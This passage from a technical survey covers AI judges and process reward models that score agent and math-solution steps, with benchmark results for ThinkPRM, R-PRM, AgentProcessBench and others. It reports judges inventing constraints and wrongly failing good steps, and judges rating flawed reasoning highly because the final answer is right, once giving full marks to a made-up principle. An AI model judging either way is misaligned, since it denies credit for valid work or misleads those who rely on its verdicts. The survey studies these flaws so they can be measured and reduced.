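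The rubric made the two Qwen models worse at judging single steps, by 6 and 13 points, and made almost no difference to the two stronger models. But it helped all four models judge reports at both levels of detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 23.2% to 56.9% when it judged reports one passage at a time. The researchers suggest that errors in a report match the rubric's dimensions fairly well, but that judging a trajectory requires tracking evidence across steps and calibrating several scores at once, which is too hard for weaker models. Some of the gain on reports may come from averaging several scores, which breaks ties.

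Chain-of-thought prompting, where the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, increased the benefit of the rubric mainly for stronger judges on reports, and its effect on trajectories was mixed. Fine-grained judging was better at spotting local failures, such as a search that repeats an earlier one, while holistic judging was better suited to failures that depend on the whole attempt, such as reflection that never changes the agent's plan.

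The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, in which the judge had to score the original above four to seven damaged versions at once. Accuracy fell, most sharply for trajectories. Across the commercial models, the most accurate configurations had the judge compare two candidates side by side and reason in writing before deciding, and they were among the most expensive.

### Comparing whole attempts

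Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July, build on side-by-side comparison. Their method ranks whole trajectories rather than steps. The prompt contains the task, one criterion and two attempts, and the model rates the correctness of each attempt on a 20-point scale. The program takes the expected score from the token probabilities and averages it over C criteria and K repeated evaluations:

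score = (1 / CK) × Σ over criteria and repeats of ( Σ p(v) × v )

Here v runs over the points on the scale. Kwok and colleagues tested each part separately on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They measured how often the judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
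| Read the probabilities of 20 score tokens instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average 16 evaluations instead of using one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Average three criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure. The benefit of repeated evaluation levels off because repetition, like voting on labels, doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes. A single reading of the probabilities was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary scores.

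Much of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Kwok and colleagues compared one pair of attempts to speed up a database query 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, the judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times, tied the two 88 times, and never scored the wrong one higher. Expected scores on the same scale were higher for the correct attempt 69 times and for the wrong one 31 times, and on the 20-point scale the split was 77 to 23. A fair baseline for these results is to break the ordinary judge's ties at random, which would pick the correct attempt about 56 times.

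Comparing every pair of 20 attempts means judging 190 pairs. To reduce this number, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets any bias the judge has toward one position. They then compare every attempt with the few that did best. With 20 attempts per task, picking one at random solved 52.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks, comparing all pairs solved 67.4%, and comparing against the top five solved 66.3% with half as many comparisons.

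The gains over a single attempt are smaller when the agent is already strong. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks in one attempt, and choosing among five raised this to 86.5%, or three more tasks out of 89. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%, so the judge achieved a bit more than a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, choosing among attempts by three different models gave 78.2%, compared with 76.1% for the average of the three, 76.8% for the best of them alone, and 84.4% for a perfect choice. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated medical records, the success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

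Many commercial APIs hide token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues get around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis, then passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and reading Gemini's token probabilities. With one evaluation, this method was right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores.

In a small additional test on individual steps, the agent proposed several actions at each step and the judge chose one. With nine proposals instead of one, success rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. Because all the proposals at a step share a prefix, the judge only has to rank their advantages, not estimate a probability of success.

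The evidence that the score tracks progress is weaker. When the judge scored successive prefixes of a trajectory, the scores rose with the step number (rank correlation 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones). A score equal to the step number would have a perfect correlation. In a failed attempt, step value has to fall to zero by the end, so a correlation of 0.77 suggests that the judge mostly gave credit for work done.

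### What a prompted judge needs and how it fails

A prompted judge needs no training labels, but the developer still needs some labels to find out whether it works. With 250 labelled steps, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Labelling is slow even when people only review the judge's flags. In *Counsel*, this review took annotators 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory.

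A judge's results depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 located a planted error in 58.8% of trajectories when asked only for the step, but in 50.8% when also asked for the responsible agent, the type of error and a reason. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to answer with 1 or 2 instead of X or Y, the share of pairs on which it started with a verdict rose from 51% to 68%. Developers should therefore retest the judge after changing the prompt, the model or the type of task.

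Some replies contain no usable verdict because the judge ignores the format or runs out of space before it reaches a conclusion. APIs with structured output, which *Counsel* used for its judges, can force a reply into the right format, but a valid label may still not reflect a judgment. It is safer to let the judge finish, retry when the program can't find a verdict, and record how often this happens. Retrying works less well with very small models. When Villuri and colleagues gave judges a second attempt with three times as much space, Qwen3-8B reached a verdict in 95% of the unresolved cases, but Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 54%.

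Small models are also worse at judging. Qwen3-8B was the weakest of the four models in fine-grained judging on REFLECT, and better prompts don't reliably close the gap, since the rubric made it worse. Size doesn't guarantee good judging either, as Llama 3.1 70B detected none of the 140 reasoning errors when it scored whole trajectories. A developer who needs a small, cheap judge will probably have to train one.

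## Training a model to write critiques and verdicts

A generative reward model does the same job as a prompted judge, but it is fine-tuned on examples of good judging. In April 2025, Khalifa and colleagues published ThinkPRM, a simple recipe for this fine-tuning, and applied it to four open reasoning models: R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B-Preview.

### How the models judged before training

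The team first used all four as prompted judges on 2,000 solutions from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Each model had to critique every step and then answer yes or no on whether the whole solution was correct. Changing a few words in the instruction moved F1 by up to 3 or 4 points, but changing the form of the answer moved it far more. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.6 with a single yes or no, 40.1 when it had to label every step, and 65.4 when it had to name the first wrong step before answering.

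More than half of the 1.5B model's replies contained no usable verdict, as did 13% to 19% of the 14B model's. Sometimes a model tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, then answered in the wrong format. Other replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The 14B model's accurate replies were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones varied widely in length, with a spike between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens.

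In one case, the 14B model was checking a 16-step solution that evaluates a continued fraction. It found a faulty multiplication in step 6 and concluded that everything from there on was flawed, which was enough for a "no". Instead of answering, it went on to check the value numerically. Its algebra had correctly given √2, but the numerical check gave 1 + √2, and it kept redoing the algebra to explain the difference.

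### The recipe

Khalifa and colleagues trained the models on critiques that avoid these failures. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give QwQ-32B-Preview solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, and ask it to critique each step and mark it "correct" or "incorrect". Sample four replies per solution.

2. Keep a reply only if it has a readable verdict for every step, every verdict matches the human label, and the reply is at most 4,096 tokens long. Cut off anything after the last verdict. Stop at 1,000 replies, balanced between solutions with right and wrong final answers.

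3. Fine-tune each model on these 1,000 replies. For the two larger models, the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The 14B model took an hour and a half on one GPU.

4. To judge a new solution, let the model write its critique, append the question "Is the solution correct?", and read the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

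The training critiques average 1,037 tokens and together contain 8,099 step verdicts. Only 625 of these verdicts mark an error, so the models had few examples of mistakes to learn from. In one example, a solution takes seven steps to find the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet. The critique checks each step in a sentence or two and ends with a yes.

Appending the question in step 4 forces the judge to answer even if its critique is unfinished. The score covers everything the judge has read, so scoring each of the coding agent's 40 steps this way would take 40 calls, one per prefix.

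A judge trained this way learns step correctness, because that is what the PRM800K labels record. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a developer without human labels could filter the critiques against rollout labels instead. This would bring the training target closer to step value, but a filter that requires the verdict to match the label tends to discard critiques that flag harmless errors, such as the typo in step 9.

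### What the training changed

The table shows results on OlympiadBench before and after fine-tuning. Random guessing scores 39.1.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable replies before | Unusable replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

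Much of the 14B model's gain probably comes from finishing its replies. Its share of unusable replies fell by 11 percentage points, and if the trained model judged most of those cases correctly, that would account for roughly 10 of the 14.5 points. QwQ-32B-Preview improved even though it gave more unusable replies on this set after training. Khalifa and colleagues found QwQ-32B-Preview hard to train with LoRA and expect full fine-tuning to fix the problem.

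The "before" column also uses the single yes-or-no prompt, which was not the best one. The untrained 14B model scored 77.7 when it had to name the first wrong step, and measured against that score, the gain from training is 9.6 points instead of 14.5. For QwQ-32B-Preview, using the better prompt as the baseline reduces the gain from 22.5 points to 7.7. A developer should therefore try several prompts before deciding that a model needs training.

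These F1 scores are not comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores, which require the judge to find the exact step with the error. Khalifa and colleagues appear to score only the final yes or no, because random guessing could hardly reach 39.1 if the judge had to locate the error.

### 8,000 labels against 712,000

The baseline was a classifier judge fine-tuned from the same base model on the whole PRM800K training set, about 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM used about 8,000 labels, about a ninetieth as many, and still beat the classifier by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench.

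ThinkPRM-14B also chose better solutions. On 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with up to 32 attempts at each, it did as well as the classifier or better at every number of attempts. The program added up the scores of all attempts that reached the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the program picked the single highest-scoring attempt, and ThinkPRM did better than the classifier.

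The 1.5B version of ThinkPRM guided a small Llama model's beam search on the same 100 problems, choosing among four possible next steps for each partial solution. The Llama model solved about 5 percentage points more problems with ThinkPRM than with the classifier. With a beam of 16 partial solutions, ThinkPRM also outperformed the best ready-made process reward model tested by more than 7 points, although that model is larger and was trained on far more data.

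The gap in guided search was five problems out of 100, so it could partly be luck. The setup may also have put the classifier at a disadvantage. The program used the classifier's score for the last step as the score for the whole solution, but PRM800K has no labels after the first mistake, so the classifier was never trained to score the end of a solution that went wrong early. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would have let a low score on an early step count toward the total.

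The figure of 8,000 also slightly understates the labels needed, because it counts only the critiques that passed the filter, and rejecting the others took labels too. Performance had not levelled off at that number. When Khalifa and colleagues used all of PRM800K to filter a larger sample, they got 65,000 critiques. Judges trained on those chose better solutions to the MATH problems but did somewhat worse outside mathematics.

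Khalifa and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 with the same headline results.

### Filtering by steps or by final answers

Checking every step verdict against a human label is the expensive part of this method. Khalifa and colleagues tested a cheaper filter that needs only the final answer. It keeps a critique if the solution's answer is right and the critique marks the last step correct, or if the answer is wrong and the critique marks the last step incorrect. This filter kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter. They trained the 1.5B model on each set, and the judge trained on the larger set performed substantially worse in guided search.

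The final-answer filter cannot catch a critique that approves a flawed step in a solution that still reaches the correct answer. ProcessBench found that such solutions are common on hard problems. A model trained on such critiques learns to overlook errors.

*ScalePRM* reports a similar effect when the model labelling the steps can see the correct answer. Judges trained on those labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, while judges trained on labels from a vote among independent verifications of each step scored 67.5. The paper's explanation is that the verifying model relies on the final answer and accepts flawed steps when that answer is right. The voted labels were also fairly accurate. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the vote on 89% of steps and a single verification on 76%.

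*SAFE* (2026) trains judges for questions that require facts from several sources. The judge's accuracy fell consistently when the researchers added 5,300 training examples that their automatic check against a knowledge graph had flagged as unverifiable.

### Extreme scores and early verdicts

ThinkPRM's scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, because once the model has written its critique, it assigns nearly all the probability to either yes or no. This makes it hard to rank several attempts that all score about 0.99. It's a bigger problem for estimating advantage by subtracting one score from the next, because a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.15 and one that lowers it from 0.70 to 0.40 could both appear as a fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

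Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that when the judge marks one step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to do the same for the steps that follow. With the coding agent, a judge that flags the typo in step 9 might also flag the repair in step 10. Giving each step its own call should reduce this, because the judge's input then no longer includes its earlier verdicts.

### R-PRM: one analysis per step

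The judge in *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reads the problem and the steps so far, writes an analysis of the latest step, and answers yes or no to whether that step is correct. The analysis follows a fixed outline in which the judge reviews the previous steps, says what the current step is doing, traces where its numbers come from, checks it for contradictions and then checks the calculation. By default the judge writes ten analyses of each step, and the score is the average probability of "yes".

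One example problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime that does not give another prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution identifies 19 as prime but never reverses it, and settles on 23. Two classifier judges gave that last step scores of 0.99 and 0.86, presumably because its reasoning about 23 is sound. R-PRM rechecked the smaller primes and gave the same step 0.05.

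She et al. started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, so they first had to teach it to write good analyses. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write four analyses of each labelled step in PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. This gave about 289,000 examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

They then put the rejected analyses to use. Each of 269,000 training pairs contains one analysis that reached the right verdict and one that reached the wrong verdict on the same step. The method, direct preference optimization, makes the good analysis more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model from the first stage. With p for the probability under the model in training and p₀ for the probability under the frozen copy, the loss is

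loss = −log σ( β log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − β log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how strongly the training responds to changes in the probabilities. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good analysis and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22. This stage needs no new labels.

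The table gives results on ProcessBench, averaged over its four sets of problems, with F1 in its usual sense.

| Judge | Errors located | Sound solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 44% | 91% | 58.0 |
| Classifier judge trained on PRM800K | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |
| R-PRM after fine-tuning | 54% | 83% | 65.2 |
| R-PRM after preference training | 65% | 77% | 70.4 |

She et al. report an average F1 of 58.5 for the classifier, but its four F1 scores average 56.5. With either figure, the 7B judge scored higher than both the classifier and the 70B model that wrote the judge's training analyses. Some of the judge's lead comes from averaging many analyses. With two per step instead of ten, R-PRM's F1 was 62.8.

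Both training stages made the judge stricter. It located more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, the final version wrongly rejected about a third of the sound solutions, so using it to reward steps would penalise a lot of good work.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of cutoff. She et al. counted a step as correct if it scored above 0.5, which suits R-PRM but is too lenient for the classifier. On PRMBench, a second benchmark that covers nine kinds of flaws such as circular reasoning and missing conditions, the classifier scored 58.3 at this cutoff and R-PRM scored 66.8. At its best cutoff, the classifier would have scored 8.2 points higher, nearly closing the gap. Finding that cutoff takes some labelled steps, but far fewer than training does.

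R-PRM's lead was also smaller when it chose among complete solutions. In tests by She and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted problems from six mathematics datasets. In guided search, the system sampled eight possible next steps at each point and kept the one the judge scored highest.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 41.0% |
| Most common answer of eight | 48.0% |
| Best of eight, classifier judge | 47.7% |
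| Best of eight, R-PRM | 49.6% |
| Guided search, classifier judge | 43.8% |
| Guided search, R-PRM | 49.4% |
| Perfect choice among eight | 61.4% |

In best-of-8, R-PRM beat the classifier by 1.9 points and a simple vote, which needs no judge, by 1.6. In guided search, where the judge has to rate unfinished work, it beat the classifier by 5.6 points.

### How many labels a judge needs

R-PRM saves fewer labels than ThinkPRM. Trained on 64,000 examples, it scored about 60 on ProcessBench and beat the classifier trained on 265,000, a saving of about fourfold compared with ninetyfold for ThinkPRM. With 12,800 examples it scored 52.6 and did not beat the classifier. The difference in savings probably comes from the starting models, since the one used for ThinkPRM could already check reasoning at length and mainly had to learn to finish and give a verdict.

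Results with other starting models and problems fit this explanation. *VRPRM* (2025) trains a judge for problems that combine text and images, starting from an 8B reasoning model that scored 42.5 on a benchmark of such solutions. Fine-tuning on 5,500 step labels raised the score to 66.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.2, 7 points above an earlier judge trained on 400,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) report that their 7B judge, trained on 23,000 examples, beat a 72B classifier on ProcessBench when it judged each step several times. Their labels came from rollouts and a model's checks, which reduced human labour but took a lot of compute.

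The more recent *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) needs no step labels. It trains a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to think about each solution, label every step and then give a verdict on the whole. The reward depends only on the final verdict, but the training algorithm credits every token in the reply equally. Replies that check the steps accurately are more likely to reach the right verdict, so the model also gets better at checking steps. After training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong, it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench.

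This seems to conflict with the filtering test, where final-answer labels produced a much worse judge. One possible reason is that Khalifa and colleagues trained their model to imitate every critique that passed the filter, including those that reached the right verdict by luck. Reinforcement learning also rewards lucky replies, but it compares several sampled replies to the same solution, so careful checking can earn more reward on average. The starting model may also explain much of the result. Reasoning models can score this well without being trained to judge, and the results that She and colleagues list include 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini as a prompted judge.

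Critiques are not essential for saving labels either. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a classifier judge on the solutions in PRM800K without any of the labels. They insert a plus sign after each step that they suppose is correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and ask how likely an ordinary language model finds those signs. Suppose that in a three-step solution the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the three steps. The possible positions of the first error then score as follows:

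| First error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

Gadetsky and colleagues score several solutions in one prompt, so that the model can draw on the others when judging each one. They then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to pick high-scoring positions. The trained judge reads one solution at a time, like any classifier. It located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same model's untrained probabilities, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In best-of-8 it was competitive with judges trained on human labels. They didn't compare it with an untrained judge that writes a critique, which might have been harder to beat. Like voting, the method probably can't correct the base model's consistent mistakes.

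Training a judge to give its verdict as text can work better than training it to output a number, even with the same labels. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trained both kinds of judge on 18,000 coding-agent trajectories, labelled by whether the agent had fixed the bug. One kind had an added scoring layer that outputs a number, and the other gave its verdict as text. The text version was better at both 8B and 32B. Both kinds judge whole trajectories, and a text verdict can be a single word, so the result is weak evidence on whether writing a critique helps.

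## Using a reasoning model as the judge

A reasoning model used as a judge takes the same prompt as any other prompted judge, but it reasons at length before giving its verdict. Its developer trained it to do this, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers.

Zheng and colleagues give an example from QwQ-32B-Preview. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of 152. The judge marks the first two steps correct. At the third, it lists several true identities and rules one out as irrelevant. It then tests the claim with an angle of 30°, gets −√3/2 on one side and √3/2 on the other, and reports the third step as the first error. Reasoning before giving a verdict let the judge check the claim with a calculation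 that isn't in the solution, and it did not need to solve for n. A classifier judge has to detect the same error in a single pass.

### Scores on ProcessBench

The early evidence for reasoning models as judges dates from December 2024, when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an ordinary model, with o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. All figures are percentages except F1.

| Problems | GPT-4o: errors located | GPT-4o: sound solutions passed | GPT-4o: F1 | o1-mini: errors located | o1-mini: sound solutions passed | o1-mini: F1 |
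|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 70.0 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 88.9 | 97.9 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 54.4 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 83.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| Average | | | 61.9 | | | 87.9 |

R-PRM's training made its judge find more errors but also reject more sound solutions, whereas o1-mini found more errors than GPT-4o and rejected fewer sound solutions. On OlympiadBench, GPT-4o rejected 42% of the sound solutions and o1-mini rejected 4%. The two models differ in more than deliberation, so deliberation may not account for all of the 26-point gap.

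o1-mini can't have earned these scores just by solving each problem and comparing answers. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 500 reach a wrong answer and 259 reach the right one. The model located the error in 74.8% of them, or about 568. Even if it succeeded on all 500 with a wrong answer, it must have found at least 68 errors in solutions whose answer was right.

The result for QwQ-32B-Preview is less certain. Its average F1 of 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight replies, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini were scored on one reply each. When Zheng and colleagues took a single reply from QwQ, always choosing the most likely next token, its average F1 was 49.1, well below GPT-4o's. Voting added 22 points for QwQ but only about 3 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model from the same company. Part of QwQ's gain may come from the change in sampling method, since always choosing the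 most likely token could make a reasoning model get stuck repeating itself.

Newer ordinary models still score below o1-mini. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, reports an average F1 of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 as prompted judges. Its o1-mini scores match the 2024 scores on all four problem sets, so the researchers probably copied them rather than rerunning the model with their own prompt.

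Reasoning is less reliable in small models. The same September paper tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on ProcessBench, and the thinking version scored 60.3 against 63.8 for the ordinary one. Most of the shortfall came from the grade-school problems, where it scored 52.1 against 64.8. Khalifa and colleagues found that small reasoning models also tend to loop or answer in the wrong format, which may explain some of the shortfall. But when the two versions chose among eight solutions to each problem, the thinking version did slightly better, choosing correctly 72.8% of the time against 71.6%.

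### Solving the task instead of judging the steps

Training on problems with known answers makes a model good at finding answers, so when asked to judge a solution, it may solve the problem itself and approve every step if the answers match. This method misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer, though it works when a flawed solution also has a wrong answer.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge catches flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and kept the answers, but removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model replace the argument with a circular one. The judge graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

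Each of nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When a solution's answer and reasoning were both right or both wrong, each model graded at least 90% of solutions correctly. When the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, o1 caught 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of their problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws. The people had only grade-school problems, while the models also had competition problems, so the comparison is rough.

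In one case, a set of 60 toy cars and trucks has twice as many cars as trucks, and the problem is to find the number of trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and concludes that the answer must be 20 because 20 is the number that works. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. It credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote, and called the invented principles unnecessary but harmless.

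Sun and colleagues then tested whether the correct final answer had caused these errors. They took damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Replacing only the model's internal activations for the answer, so that the text still showed the correct one, flipped between 52.2% and 85.6%. This is good evidence that the answer influences the judgment of the steps. The evidence that models do this by solving the problem first is weaker, because it rests on another language model's classification of their written reasoning, which agreed with a human check in 74% of cases. Sun and colleagues attribute the behavior to training that rewards only final answers, but they did not test that explanation.

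Some of the planted flaws are also debatable. The models did worst on solutions with a deleted step, and people were close to chance on those too, perhaps because graders disagree about how much a solution may leave out.

For step value, approving a flawed solution with the right answer is a smaller mistake, since the attempt did succeed. A bigger problem is that the judge may rate a step by its own ability instead of the policy's. At step 12 of the coding example, a strong reasoning model might read the error trace, see that the bug is in pricing.py, and rate the agent's chances highly because the fix looks easy. The agent's real chance is 0.15, because it has settled on the wrong file and rarely reconsiders. The judge can also rate a step too low. At step 7, a judge that has already guessed the location of the bug might treat the agent's empty search as wasted effort, although the search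 raised this agent's chance of success by 0.10.

### Agent steps: AgentProcessBench

AgentProcessBench, which Fan and colleagues published in March 2026, has 200 tasks from HotpotQA (questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA, BFCL (tasks that require correct calls to software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations governed by a company policy). Five models each attempted every task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total.

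Two people labelled each trajectory independently, marking each step +1 (correct), 0 (neutral) or −1 (harmful) and applying the error-propagation rule. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. The annotators could see official solutions and the labels of three language models, which might have swayed them, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 trajectories without the models' labels. Their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

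Each of the 20 judges reads a whole trajectory in one call, writes its reasoning about every step, and then labels all the steps. It is prompted to judge each step only on the information available at that point, although it can see how the attempt ended. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge's first −1 falls on the same step as the annotators' first −1, or in which neither used −1.

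Eight models appear both with and without thinking. In the last two Qwen3 rows, the thinking and non-thinking versions are separately trained models rather than one model with thinking turned on or off.

| Judge | Step accuracy, thinking off | Step accuracy, thinking on | First-error accuracy, thinking off | First-error accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 58.8% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
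| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | 58.9% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-30B (2507) | 65.0% | 68.5% | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |

Thinking improved step accuracy for all eight models, by 3 points on average, and first-error accuracy for six of them. Gemini-3-Flash's largest gain, almost 11 points, was in finding the first error, which depends on following the attempt closely. Every judge did worse on the longest quarter of attempts, but Gemini's performance fell sharply without thinking and much less with it.

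A judge that labelled every step +1 would have a step accuracy of about 63%, because annotators marked that share of all steps correct. Qwen3-8B scores below this baseline without thinking and matches it with thinking. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no thinking version, scores 54.4%.

Thinking also made judges worse on some tasks. GPT-5.2-Chat, a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for conversation, beat the thinking version on both sets of multi-turn tool tasks. Its step accuracy was 71.6% against 64.9% on BFCL, and 80.4% against 75.2% on τ²-Bench. On BFCL, it found the first error in 58.0% of trajectories, compared with 44.4% for the thinking version. On HotpotQA and GAIA, the thinking version was slightly ahead. Fan and colleagues suggest that chat models have had more training on dialogue, while thinking models suit hard single-turn questions. Another possible cause is that judges sometimes over-interpret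 a rule or invent a constraint and mark a good step as wrong, a mistake Fan and colleagues found when reading the judges' replies.

Judges more often make the opposite mistake and rate steps too highly. Fan and colleagues examined the labels of Gemini-3-Flash and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B and found that both gave +1 too often, Qwen3 more so. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they usually mistook for correct ones. It often becomes clear only later whether a neutral step was useful, for example when the agent uses or ignores a page it retrieved. But only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a judge could get every one of them wrong and lose only about 5 points of step accuracy. A developer who cares about exploration, like the coding agent's search in step 7, should measure accuracy on neutral steps separately.

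### Selecting among eight attempts on GAIA

Fan and colleagues also had judges pick one of eight attempts at each GAIA task. The simplest method takes the first attempt that the judge predicts will succeed. Another takes the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps. A two-stage method keeps the attempts that the judge predicts will succeed, then uses the step labels to choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was right.

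| Judge | Predicted outcome only | Share of +1 steps | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, thinking off | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

A majority vote among the eight answers, with no judge, was right 49.1% of the time. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have been right 77.4% of the time. These percentages all match whole numbers of tasks out of 53, so each task is worth almost 2 points. In the two-stage method, thinking raised DeepSeek's score by eight tasks and Qwen3's by four.

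DeepSeek's improvement is surprising, because thinking hardly changed its accuracy on GAIA's steps. Step accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.2%, and first-error accuracy rose from 48.0% to 49.2%. Much of the gain probably came from better predictions of the outcome, which were right for five more tasks even without step labels. The benchmark's average scores therefore don't reliably show which judge will choose best.

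The error-propagation rule also affected the results. When Fan and colleagues told the judges to rate every step independently instead, the two-stage result for DeepSeek with thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, and Gemini's fell from 58.5% to 52.8%. DeepSeek without thinking improved from 49.1% to 52.8%, a difference of two tasks. Under the rule, every step after an uncorrected mistake counts against the attempt, so the share of +1 steps roughly measures how long the agent stayed on a path that could succeed. This share is closer to step value than a count of separate errors, but it only helps if the judge can tell where a mistake's effects end.

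### Training a judge to deliberate

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to reason specifically for judging. *Reward Reasoning Model* (May 2025) starts from open reasoning models and trains them to compare two whole answers to a question. The judge reasons about both and then names the better one, with no ties allowed. Its reward is +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Nobody has to write example critiques, because the reward depends only on the choice.

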